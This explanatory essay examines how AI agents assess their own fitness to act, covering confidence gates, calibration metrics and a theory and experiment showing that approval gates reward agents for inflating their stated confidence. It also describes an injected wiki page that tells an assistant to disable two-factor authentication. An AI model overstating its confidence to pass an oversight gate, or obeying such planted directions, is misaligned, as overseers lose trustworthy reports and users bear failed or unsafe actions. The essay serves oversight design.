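# How far an AI system can be trusted to judge its own fitness to act

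## What it means for an AI system to judge its own fitness to act

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to work on a task over many steps. Agents write software, sort support requests and book travel. At many points in this work, an agent can either take the next action or stop and ask a person. Often the agent makes that choice itself, relying on self-assessment, a system's own judgement of whether it can do a task, is doing it well, or has done it.

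When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a memory leak in a function that processes images, the agent can write its change straight into the developer's files or show a draft and wait. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives a nearly identical example in which the agent should make the change directly, because the developer has switched on an option to apply code automatically. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, instead decides based on its own confidence, which it rates green, yellow or red, according to Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025). If it is unsure about its plan, it waits for approval. Otherwise it proceeds and takes comments later.

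The developer's switch controls whether the agent may edit the files, while Devin's rating is an estimate of how likely the edit is to work. An agent can easily have permission to make an edit that is likely to fail, or lack permission to make one that is likely to work.

### Three questions

Fitness to act means being able to do the task, being authorised to do it, and having read the situation correctly.

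The most obvious part of fitness to act is ability, which here means whether the change would stop the leak and leave the image function working. This depends on the request as well as the agent. Cognition says underspecified prompts are one of the biggest obstacles to a successful session. When Devin's rating is not green, Devin asks clarifying questions, and the answers can raise the rating.

However skilled an AI system is, it is authorised to do only what somebody has permitted. OpenAI's rules call for a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the assistant both understand. The scope sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The assistant first states the terms, including a budget of $4,000 and a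 24-hour limit, and asks the user to confirm them. After that it may not go outside the scope, even if doing so seems to serve the user. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds AI models, draws the same distinction between what an agent can do and what it may do. It describes systems in which the surrounding software enforces permissions written as explicit rules.

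The remaining question, which is easier to overlook, is whether the agent is right about its situation. A capable and authorised agent may still be working on the wrong copy of a database, or following instructions that did not come from its user. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page, but an attacker has added directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user is entitled to make the request and the assistant is able to carry it out, but it should notice that the directions look wrong and check with the user first. OpenAI does not leave the model to judge whether its side effects are real. Unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, the model should act as if they are, even when it is probably inside a simulation or a test.

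The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a design for workspaces that people and agents share, makes a similar distinction when an agent declines to act. The agent labels its abstention with a category, such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary, and the coordinating software escalates the decision to the appropriate person or group. The category is more informative than a low score alone, because a reviewer who sees "authority boundary" knows that the agent needs permission and that more evidence would not help.

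### Before, during and after the task

An agent can judge its fitness at different moments, and different things hang on the verdict each time.

Devin gives a rating at the start of a session and another once it has made a plan. Through its links to Linear and Jira, two services teams use to track their work, it can also rate a list of issues without starting on any of them. A team can then use these self-assessments to assign Devin only the issues with the highest ratings.

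Other doubts arise only in the middle of a task. In one example from the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol*, a support agent finds that a customer who wants to cancel an order has two active orders. It sends a short question with fixed options and a default in case nobody answers in time, then completes the task. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends a cruder method, a limit on retries. An agent that repeatedly fails to understand what a customer wants hands over to a person when it reaches the limit. It does not have to recognise that it is in trouble, because the limit is a simple count.

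The agent also judges whether the work is done. In the memory-leak example, it finishes by reporting that the function now frees its temporary image. A busy developer may not check any further, so a wrong report can leave a fault in place that nobody is looking for. The agent should be better able to judge at this point than earlier, since it has seen the code and perhaps run the tests. But its judgment is less useful after it has acted. If a payment has already left the account, for example, a well-founded doubt can lead someone to correct the mistake but can't prevent it.

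### The confidence gate

Several deployed designs use an agent's self-assessment to decide whether it may act alone. A confidence gate, for example, allows this only if the agent's stated confidence passes a threshold. GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, released a confidence gate in public preview in July for agents that tidy a project's issues (its list of bug reports and requests). The agent rates its confidence in each change as high, medium or low, and the project's settings determine which ratings are enough for it to act alone.

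GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* lists four settings. Under the default, "Cautious", only changes the agent rates as high-confidence take effect automatically, and the rest wait for a person. "Balanced" also lets routine, clear-cut changes through. The strictest setting has a person review everything, so the agent's rating makes no difference to what gets through. Under the loosest, the agent holds back only what it has flagged as uncertain. The settings cover labels, types, fields, assignees and the closing of issues, but not code, so most mistakes should be easy to undo.

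GitHub calls approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly instead of proposing it. GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* explains how to make a workflow fail if the agent leaves out its rating, but this check doesn't ensure that the rating is good.

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a design guide for regulated settings, Safin and Balta (2026) call this general pattern escalation: a pause that the agent itself starts, based on its own assessment. They contrast it with a checkpoint, a pause that comes at a fixed step however confident the agent is. One of their examples is a public-sector organisation that uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right unit. The designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch. As the document classifier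 became more accurate, they left that checkpoint out of the working system and used an escalation rule instead, so that an expert sees only the items where the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. The confidence comes from a conventional classifier inside the system rather than from a language model describing itself, but expert review still depends on the system's own assessment, so a document that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence is sent without review.

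Designers often combine confidence with other triggers. Zhou and colleagues list irreversible operations, sensitive data and low confidence as common reasons for an agent to halt. OpenAI's practical guide names repeated failure and high-risk actions, such as large refunds, as its two main triggers, and neither uses the agent's stated confidence. The guide also suggests rating each tool in advance on factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and these ratings don't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed.

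Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a separate classifier that reviews each action taken by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. This is an external check on fitness because its result does not depend on what the agent says about itself. The agent still does some self-assessment, since after a block it either looks for a safer route or asks the user. The software returns to manual approvals only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

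### Measuring confidence

A gate can work only as well as the confidence figures it receives, and those figures should be both calibrated and discriminating. They are calibrated if they match how often the agent succeeds, so about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence should succeed. They are discriminating if they are higher for tasks that will succeed than for tasks that will fail. Confidence figures can have either property without the other.

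Suppose two models attempt the same ten tasks and succeed on the same four. Model A's estimate of its chance of success is 40% on every task. Model B's estimate is 95% on the four tasks where it succeeds and 85% on the six where it fails.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 40% | 89% |
| Actual success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 49 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
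| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.53 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Overconfidence is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. Model A is not overconfident, but its estimates are no use for deciding which tasks to delegate to it. Model B is very overconfident, yet it gives every task it completes a higher chance of success than any task it fails.

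AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. Model B gives the success higher confidence in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. Model A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

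Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across bands of confidence, with each band weighted by the number of tasks in it. With bands ten points wide, Model B's four successes fall in the top band, where it stated 95% confidence and always succeeded, a gap of 0.05. Its six failures fall in the band below, where it stated 85% and never succeeded, a gap of 0.85. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.53. With a single band from 80% to 100%, the ECE would be 0.49, so two ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same bands.

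The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over the tasks. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and here it ranks Model A above Model B, which might not help a team that needs to sort its tasks. With a reliable record of how Model B's past figures turned out, the team could learn to read 95% as "yes" and 85% as "no". It could not do this with Model A, because Model A's figures are all the same.

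The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means an agent gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If an agent believes its chance of success is p and states q, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. Its choice of q affects only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p.

With ratings in words, like GitHub's, an observer can check whether changes rated "high" turn out better than those rated "low", but cannot check calibration until someone decides how often changes rated "high" should turn out well.

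### When to act

How confident should an agent be before it acts alone? Say that a successful action brings a gain g, a failed one causes a loss L, and stopping to ask brings neither. If the chance of success is p, acting is worth pg − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive when

p > L / (g + L).

If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, it is 90%.

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success but states 92%. Because 92% is above the 90% threshold, it acts. The action is worth 0.7g − 0.3 × 9g = −2g on average, a loss twice the size of the gain from a success. If the agent had stated 70%, it would have stopped to ask.

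At a threshold of 90%, Model B's four successes pass and its six failures do not, but only because the threshold happens to fall between its two figures. If the loss shrinks to four times the gain, the threshold drops to 80% and all ten tasks pass. That produces four gains of g and six losses of 4g, or −20g in total. Model A asks every time under either threshold, which does no damage but saves no one any work.

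The formula leaves out the drawbacks of asking. OpenAI warns that too many trivial requests could train users to confirm everything automatically. If the drawbacks of each question amount to half of g, then with L at nine times g the threshold falls from 90% to 85%. The size of the loss also depends partly on how the system is designed. Safin and Balta describe write staging, in which an agent writes to a draft that someone can discard before it becomes the official record. If staging cut the loss from 9g to g, the formula's threshold would fall from 90% to 50%.

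p must also account for the chance that the agent has misread its situation. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a clean-up command will work on the test database and 90% sure that it is looking at the test database. If running the command on any other database counts as a failure, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, which is below the 90% bar. Authorisation is separate from p, and an agent that lacks permission should not act however high p is.

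All of this relies on the agent's own estimate of p. The agent may overestimate p by mistake, as experimenters have often found language models do. It may also have a conflict of interest, because a gate lets it finish the task only if its estimate is high. Training that rewards finished tasks can then reward inflated estimates.

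## Theory: the incentive to overstate confidence

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, express an agent's conflict of interest over a confidence gate as a formula. In their model an agent picks an action and reports a confidence r that the action will succeed. An overseer then approves the action with probability q(r), which depends on the report. The agent knows its true chance of success, p, and the overseer does not. The agent's payoff is

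V(r) = w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R.

The first term rewards accuracy. S is a proper scoring rule, and the weight w_C sets how much accuracy counts. The second term rewards acting alone. R is the task reward, between 0 and 1, which the agent receives only if the overseer approves, and w_A sets how much this reward counts. Under the Brier score, S(r, p) is −(r − p)², omitting a part that does not depend on the report. The sign is negative because the agent is maximising.

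If w_A is zero, only the proper score is left, so the best report is p. Lovén (2026) finds in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* that this holds whatever the quality of the agent's information. But a small exaggeration lowers the expected score very little, which matters once w_A is above zero.

### How far the best report moves

Take the simplest link between confidence and approval, q(r) = r, so that a report of 70% gives a 70% chance of approval. Let R be 1. The payoff is then

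V(r) = −w_C(r − p)² + w_A r.

Its slope is −2w_C(r − p) + w_A, which is zero at

r = p + w_A / (2w_C).

Suppose the true chance of success is 0.6 and w_A is 0.3 times w_C. The best report is then 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. In units of w_C, the honest report scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, while a report of 0.75 scores 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.15² = 0.2025. The first percentage point of exaggeration adds 0.003 to the score and loses 0.0001, which is why any positive w_A moves the best report above the true chance of success.

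This distortion is fairly harmless because an overseer who knew the ratio could recover the system's actual estimate by subtracting 15 percentage points from each report. The exception is at the top of the scale, where every task with a chance of success above 85% gets a report of 100%. The amount of inflation depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the same ratio raises the report for a 60% task only to about 67%, and reports for tasks close to 0% or 100% rise less.

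A gate does more damage. Say the overseer approves every report of 0.8 or more and rejects the rest. Raising a report from 0.6 to 0.75 now gains nothing, so the best report is either the truth or exactly 0.8. Exaggerating pays whenever

w_A R > w_C (0.8 − p)².

With the same ratio of 0.3 and R = 1, the agent gains by overstating its confidence on tasks with a true chance of success as low as about 25.2%. At 26%, the penalty for reporting 80% is 0.54² = 0.2916, slightly less than the 0.3 gained from approval, so the agent reports 80%. At 25%, the penalty rises to 0.3025, so the agent reports the true 25%.

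By the formula for when to act, the threshold is an 80% chance of success when success gains g and failure loses 4g. If a task with a 26% chance of success passes this threshold, its expected value is 0.26g − 0.74 × 4g = −2.7g. The overseer can't correct for this by subtracting a constant from the reported confidence, because the system reports 80% for tasks with a true chance of 26% and for tasks with a true chance of 79%.

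An overseer could instead compare reports with results, but this takes time. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of results needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the inflation. Suppose an agent reports an 80% chance of success on tasks where the true chance is 26%. By the bound they use, about 21 results are enough to detect this if the overseer accepts a 5% risk of either a false alarm or a missed detection. Detecting an inflation of 15 points takes about 270 results, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 2,400. The results must come from tasks with similar reports and similar inflation. Detection is easier when the agent reports 100%, since a single failure then disproves the report. Even when 21 results are enough, around 15 of the approved actions would have failed before the overseer had enough evidence.

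### Helpful, calibrated and autonomous

The "trilemma" in the paper's title concerns three properties. An agent is fully helpful if it always chooses the action with the highest task reward. It is fully calibrated if its stated confidence equals its true chance of success on every task. It is fully autonomous if the overseer approves everything it proposes. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can have all three if the best action's chance of success is below the overseer's approval threshold on some tasks.

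On one of these tasks, an agent that is both helpful and calibrated chooses the best action and reports its true chance of success. That chance is below the threshold, so the gate blocks the action and the agent is not fully autonomous. If 30% of tasks are of this kind, such an agent can act alone on at most 70%.

With a sharp threshold, an agent can have any two of the properties. It can choose well, report honestly and accept that some actions will need permission. It can choose well and inflate its reports to get everything approved. Or it can report honestly and propose only actions safe enough to pass, such as a narrow fix instead of the full repair the user wanted. This last option works only if every task has a safe enough action.

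The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions. A gate that stops actions when an agent honestly reports low confidence cannot approve everything from an honest agent, and stopping those actions is the reason for having a gate. Lovén and colleagues call the result "a structural trade-off, not a catastrophic failure". The payoff is more worrying because it determines which property the agent gives up, and with a large enough w_A the agent gives up calibration.

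The theorem also depends on a demanding definition of calibration. Lovén and colleagues require the reported confidence to be right on each task, because an agent that is right only on average can still act when it shouldn't. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 70% chance on the other half. If it reports 82.5% on every task, its expected calibration error is zero, because 82.5% of its tasks succeed, and it passes an 80% gate every time. This agent is helpful, autonomous and, by the usual measure, calibrated. But its reports are as useless for sorting tasks as Model A's were, and half of the actions it takes alone should have been stopped at the gate. An audit that measures only calibration error would miss the problem.

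### The overseer's best rule

An overseer who expects an AI system to overstate its confidence can plan for it. Ideally, the overseer would approve every task whose chance of success is above p_min, the chance at which approving a task breaks even, and none below it.

A rule under which approval rises in a straight line with confidence cannot do this. It shifts all reports up by the same amount, so approval still rises gradually with the true chance of success, and some bad tasks get through while some good ones do not. Lovén and colleagues prove that under the Brier score a sharp threshold can separate the tasks perfectly, if the overseer sets it at

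r₀ = p_min + √(w_A R / w_C).

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives an example with a break-even point of 0.4 and a ratio of 0.09. The overseer adds the square root of the ratio, 0.3, to the break-even point and sets the approval threshold at 0.7. If a task has a 41% chance of success, the penalty for claiming 70% is 0.29² = 0.0841, which is less than the 0.09 that approval is worth, so the agent exaggerates and the task is approved. If the chance is 39%, the penalty is 0.31² = 0.0961, so the agent reports honestly and the task is rejected. Tasks above 70% are approved on honest reports. The overseer therefore makes the right decision every time, even though the agent overstates the chance of success for every task between 40% and 70%.

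The rule that gives the best decisions also makes an AI system do worse if it reports its confidence honestly. This doesn't harm an overseer who only wants to sort tasks, but it misleads anyone else who relies on the figure, such as an engineer who finds "70%" in a log and doesn't know that the true chance may be 41%.

The correction has a limit, because no report can exceed 100%. Under the Brier score, the ratio w_A R / w_C must be at most (1 − p_min)². The table shows the effect for an overseer who breaks even at 80%, with R = 1.

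| w_A / w_C | Lowest true chance that passes a bar at 80% | Bar that stops every task below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 50% | None |
| 0.30 | 25% | None |

At a ratio of 0.3, even a threshold of 100% lets through every task with a chance of success above about 45%. More dangerous actions have a higher break-even point, p_min, which leaves the overseer able to tolerate less inflation. When p_min is 90%, a threshold works only if the ratio is no higher than 0.01. I think this is the most practically important result in the two papers, because people most want a gate for high-stakes actions.

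The choice of score can help. Lovén and Tarkoma extend the result to every strictly proper score, meaning one for which only the honest report is best. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because its penalty for claiming certainty and failing is infinite. Under that score, with a break-even point of 80% and a ratio of 0.3, the bar would be set at about 98%. Lovén and Tarkoma also show that approval need not switch from never to always at a single confidence level. In their example with the bar at 70%, the probability of approval can rise gradually from zero at 55% confidence to one at 70%. A more gradual rise makes some decisions wrong, though the loss is tiny when the rise is only slightly too gradual.

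To place the bar, the overseer needs to know w_A / w_C, but not how many tasks are hard or easy. The reward R must also be the same for all tasks. If some tasks in the example carried a quarter of the reward, the agent would exaggerate on them only when its actual confidence was at least 55%, and the bar at 70% would wrongly stop those between 40% and 55%.

### Training without intent

This argument does not require an agent to plan a deception. Lovén and colleagues use the payoff to describe what training rewards, and say that a model need not work out p and then decide to report something else.

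Suppose a model in training gives varied confidence reports for the same kind of task, spread evenly around the true figure. The accuracy penalty falls equally on reports that are too high and too low, so it doesn't shift the average by itself. But higher reports win approval more often and therefore receive more reward. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely, so the average report rises.

Lovén and colleagues prove this for the Brier score when the scatter is symmetric, has a single peak that falls away smoothly, and extends without limit in both directions, as a bell curve does. Real confidence reports stop at 0% and 100%, so the last condition never holds exactly, and this can change the result. In one of their counterexamples, the reports follow a bell curve centred on 20% and cut off at 0% and 100%, and the gate is at 70%. Training then pushes the reports down unless w_A is more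 than about 7.6 times w_C.

A sharp gate can also leave an honest model's reports unchanged. If the model never happens to report a figure above the bar, training has no such report to reward. Many training methods also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. This penalty limits the drift if the starting model is calibrated and stays fixed as the reference, but the drift can continue if developers update the reference between rounds. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary training can inflate confidence, and gives some conditions under which it will.

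### The experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They estimated the model's true chance of success on each question from 20 separate attempts. On 72 of the 100 questions, that chance was below a threshold of 70%.

The experimenters used best-of-N selection rather than training the model. For each question they sampled up to 32 answers, and a program selected the one with the highest payoff, calculated from the Brier score and a bonus for passing the gate. The confidence figure was an average of the probabilities that the model gave to the words or word fragments it produced. The experimenters had tried asking the model to state its confidence, but the stated figure was then 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest, whether or not the answers were correct.

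The experiment tested all 540 combinations of the number of answers to choose from (six values from 1 to 32), the ratio w_A/w_C (six values from 0 to 4), the threshold (50%, 70% or 90%) and the random seed (five values). For each combination, the experimenters measured the Brier score, the share of correct answers, the share that passed the gate and the average inflation on questions below the threshold.

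With no bonus for passing the gate, selection alone improved calibration: choosing from 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. Adding the largest bonus made the 32-answer score 41% worse, with an effect size of 1.10 (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across questions). Inflation tended to rise with the bonus and then levelled off, as the formula for a sharp gate predicts. Reported confidence also clustered just above the threshold. At a threshold of 70%, about 66% of selected answers to the hard questions had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with about 19% without selection.

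The largest reported effect size, 5.35, is the least informative. It compares inflation on questions below the threshold with inflation on those above it. When the experimenters selected answers at random, the other effects disappeared but this one remained, at 6.47. This effect reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard questions, which existed before any gate was applied. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their calculation method exaggerates the figure.

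Lovén and colleagues repeated all 540 configurations on two other open models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, and all five hypothesis tests again came out as predicted. The effect of the bonus on the Brier score was 0.76 for Gemma and 1.06 for Yi. The weakest result on both models was that inflation rose with the size of the bonus. The researchers fixed their tests before generating data but later revised two to fit the theory more closely, and they disclose both versions.

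The experiment adds somewhat less to the mathematics than five confirmed predictions might suggest. The program selected answers by the same payoff that the theory describes, so the selected answers could be expected to move towards the gate. The experiment does show that a model's confidence ordinarily varies enough for selection to have an effect, and that this effect is large at realistic sample sizes. Lovén and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether a model trained on such a payoff would learn to inflate its reports.

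### Older results on self-interested experts

Economists and computer scientists had studied much the same conflict in human experts. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that paying an expert for accurate forecasts stops working once the forecasts determine what happens. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays for improvements to the forecast, but it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses.

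If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert expects a payment of 2/9 for having corrected the solar forecast. The expert has no interest in solar power and has an incentive to lie only because the company can't check the forecast for the option it rejects.

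Chen and colleagues prove that experts have a strict incentive to be honest only if the company gives every option some chance of being chosen, even those that look bad. The payment must also give more weight to unlikely choices, so that a result from an option with a 1% chance counts a hundred times as much as one from an option certain to be chosen. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a gate that occasionally lets a low-confidence action through at random. That might be tolerable for labeling bug reports but not for deleting databases. It also wouldn't solve the problem in the trilemma, where the agent wants approval for its own sake.

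Other methods also avoid the need for random choices. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying experts for forecasts of related quantities that the company can observe whatever it decides. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that two or more forecasters can lead a decision-maker to the best action if one's gain is always another's loss. But these results, too, concern experts whose only reward is their score. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that in the gated setting, competing agents may all overstate their confidence together, and that comparing them helps to detect this but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

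The earlier work closest to the trilemma is Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), which considers an expert who cares which decision the client makes. Boutilier proposes compensating the expert for any loss when the client chooses something the expert likes less, so that the expert gains nothing by steering the decision. Lovén and Tarkoma reach a similar result with a charge instead of compensation. In their setting, honest reporting is the agent's best strategy if it pays exactly what approval is worth to it.

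They assume that an overseer cannot do this, because no one can take back what the agent gains from approval. That assumption is reasonable for a company that buys a finished model. But a developer who is still training a model sets the reward, and could give as much credit for stopping to ask as for getting approval. The agent would then have no incentive to finish tasks alone, and developers who want fewer needless questions may not accept that.

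*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) studies an expert who both recommends an action and predicts its result. Paying the expert for accurate predictions can lead to terrible recommendations. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while a bad action is certain to fail. Under the paper's version of the Brier score, an honest prediction earns 1/4 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad action. The paper proves that only payment rules that give or sell the expert a share in the client's results avoid such problems.

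For a gate, this suggests changing R. Lovén and colleagues keep R between 0 and 1, so approval never hurts the agent, even when the action is likely to fail. Suppose instead that the agent shares in the gain g from success and the loss L from failure. Approval then benefits the agent only when p is above L/(g + L), which is also the threshold the overseer wants. Below that threshold, approval would hurt the agent, and above it an honest report is enough to get approval, so the agent never has a reason to exaggerate. However, it is hard to measure L and to make the training reward reflect it. A test suite may detect that a program crashed, but not that the agent exposed a customer's records.

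### Commitment and separate roles

Lovén and colleagues offer two remedies of their own. Both give up some autonomy to keep the agent helpful and calibrated.

Under the remedy called commitment, the overseer decides in advance which actions the agent may take alone in which situations. For everything else, and whenever its chance of success is below the required threshold, the agent hands the task to a competent person or system. The user loses no quality if that delegate would choose the best action, but the benefit disappears if the delegate is a tired reviewer who approves everything.

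The proof also assumes that some mechanism forces the agent to report honestly. This is a strong assumption, because a verifier that could tell an honest report from a false one would hardly need the report. Lovén and Tarkoma show that letting the agent commit to a reporting policy beforehand wouldn't help either, because its best policy would still be the inflated one.

The list of permitted actions is more useful on its own. If approval depends only on the list, q(r) is constant and the agent again does best by reporting its confidence honestly. OpenAI's advice to rate each tool in advance by reversibility and financial impact can be applied this way. The overseer can still collect confidence reports and learn from them, as long as they don't affect whether the agent may act. But the overseer must then treat easy and hard tasks of the same type alike.

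In the other remedy, separation of roles, one part of the system acts and another, the critic, supplies the confidence figure. Developers train the critic only for accuracy and do not reward it when the actor gets approval. For the critic, w_A is zero, so its best report is p and no one has to enforce honesty. When the critic's report stops an action, the system loses whatever that action would have achieved.

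The critic must have as much information about the actor's chance of success as the actor does, which may be hard to arrange for an outside reviewer. Small errors also matter more for safety than for the critic's Brier score. If the critic's typical error is σ, its Brier penalty is proportional to σ², but the share of bad tasks it approves is proportional to σ. Reducing the typical error from 10 points to 5 therefore cuts the Brier penalty to a quarter but only halves the number of wrong approvals. A critic with an excellent Brier score can still approve a fair number of tasks just below the approval threshold.

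The actor and critic also have to stay separate throughout development. If developers later train them together on finished tasks, or keep whichever critic lets the most work through, the critic is again rewarded for approving. The same problem can arise when one model plays both roles, since training for one can change how it behaves in the other.

### The size of the reward

The agent has this incentive to overstate its confidence only if w_A is positive. If neither training nor deployment rewards it for acting alone, w_A is zero and so is the inflation. If training penalises it for acting alone, w_A is negative and the agent understates its confidence. With q(r) = r and a ratio of −0.1, it reports 55% for a task with a 60% chance of success.

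Some reward for autonomy seems likely in practice. A developer who gives a model credit for completing tasks but none for stopping to ask a question rewards autonomy, perhaps without meaning to. Even if the gate is not part of training, developers who compare several versions of a model and keep the one that finishes the most work behind a gate are selecting for high reported confidence, as the program in the experiment did.

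But no one can directly measure w_A/w_C in a real model, and Lovén and colleagues do not estimate it. They choose the ratios in their experiment themselves. The table shows that the ratio matters a lot. At 0.01, an overseer can fix the problem by raising the bar from 80% to 90%, while at 0.3 no bar is high enough under the Brier score. They note that common methods of training on human preferences contain no proper score, so w_C is zero and nothing in the reward limits inflation. Adding a proper score to training would limit the inflation but not remove it.

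The evidence cited from deployment is a study of 3,075 people in which most users came to prefer flattering AI systems because these made them feel understood. This preference may help explain why human ratings favour agreeable answers, but the study offers little evidence about what an agent gains by avoiding an approval step.

The theory predicts a pattern that an overseer could look for. If the gate were 80%, the ratio were 0.3, and tasks were spread evenly across all chances of success, reports would cluster at exactly 80%, but only about 53% of the tasks in that cluster would succeed. A cluster alone would be weak evidence of overstatement, since a model may report round numbers more often anyway. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models with gates at 80% and 85% and check whether the cluster moves with the gate.

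## Theory: whether a system can vouch for itself

An agent that gains nothing from approval has no incentive to inflate its confidence, but it can still be wrong about itself. If a developer asks it whether its judgement is reliable, it uses that same judgement to answer, so an agent with poor judgement might honestly say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts a similar point from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

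### Checking a gauge against itself

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gave the problem its name. Suppose someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. You can check the report by looking out of the window or at a photograph, but either way you are using sight to test sight. If you tested many such reports and found 97% of them true, you might conclude that sense perception is reliable. The argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion is not one of its premises, but you accepted each premise only because you already trusted your senses.

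Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example in 2000. Roxanne does not know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. She sees that it reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping. The gauge in the example does work, but one stuck on "full" would have had the same perfect record, because Roxanne never checks the reading against anything else, such as a dipstick in the tank.

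An agent bootstraps if it writes code, judges the code correct, counts this as a success and later cites its successes as evidence of skill. Tests that somebody else wrote are a more independent check, because the code can fail them even when the agent is sure the code is right.

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) describes a slightly different procedure, self-verification, in which someone asks a source directly whether it is reliable. In one example, Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" All knights and knaves say yes, and so do half of the fools. If the three types are equally common, a yes raises the chance that the stranger is a knight only from 33% to 40%.

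Barnett argues that it is a mistake to trust an unverified source on any subject, and that asking a source about itself poses no special problem. On this view, an agent's report that it has finished a task needs outside support as much as its report that it is competent.

### How much self-support to allow

One way to rule out bootstrapping is to require that we know a source is reliable before it can give us knowledge. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that without some such requirement, knowledge of reliability becomes too easy to get. But to meet the requirement, we would need a second source to establish that the first is reliable, and a third to establish that the second is. We would soon run out of sources and know nothing.

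Several philosophers accept some circularity to avoid this outcome. Alston holds that people can have good grounds for believing what they see without first having grounds for believing that sight is reliable. If so, a record of true perceptual beliefs can support the reliability of perception even though perception supplied the record. James Van Cleve also allows circular support, because the alternative is to give up on knowledge. Peter Markie's *Easy knowledge* (2005) keeps the idea that knowledge gained without first establishing the reliability of its source can provide inductive support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Markie thinks the problem with circular arguments is that they persuade poorly.

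Alston's concession is limited, because a circular argument cannot rationally convince someone who really doubts the source. It also cannot provide what Alston calls "full reflective assurance", in which every assumption has passed examination. Alston later pointed out that a believer in crystal balls could offer the same argument. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, the believer can use its record to show that it is, but this does not distinguish reliable methods from unreliable ones.

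An overseer deciding whether to let an agent act alone needs that separation. The overseer also has reason to doubt the agent's judgment of itself, because language models are often overconfident. Michael Bergmann defends some circular reasoning, but he argues that it cannot restore trust in a source once we have reason to think the source unreliable. So even his view offers little support to an agent vouching for itself.

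Self-checking can still reveal some errors. Alvin Goldman observed that if our eyesight were wrong at random, it would give us many inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. Suppose one system answers yes-or-no questions and makes a random error 20% of the time. If it answers each question twice, independently, the two answers will differ 32% of the time. Another system is also wrong 20% of the time, but always on the same questions. Its answers never differ, so repeating the questions reveals none of its errors. Likewise, an agent that consistently mistakes the live database for the test copy won't discover the mistake by checking again in the same way.

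An agent's self-assessments can still earn trust. If someone checks them against results that the agent did not judge and finds them accurate, that record is non-circular evidence for the agent's next self-assessment on a similar task.

### The off-switch game

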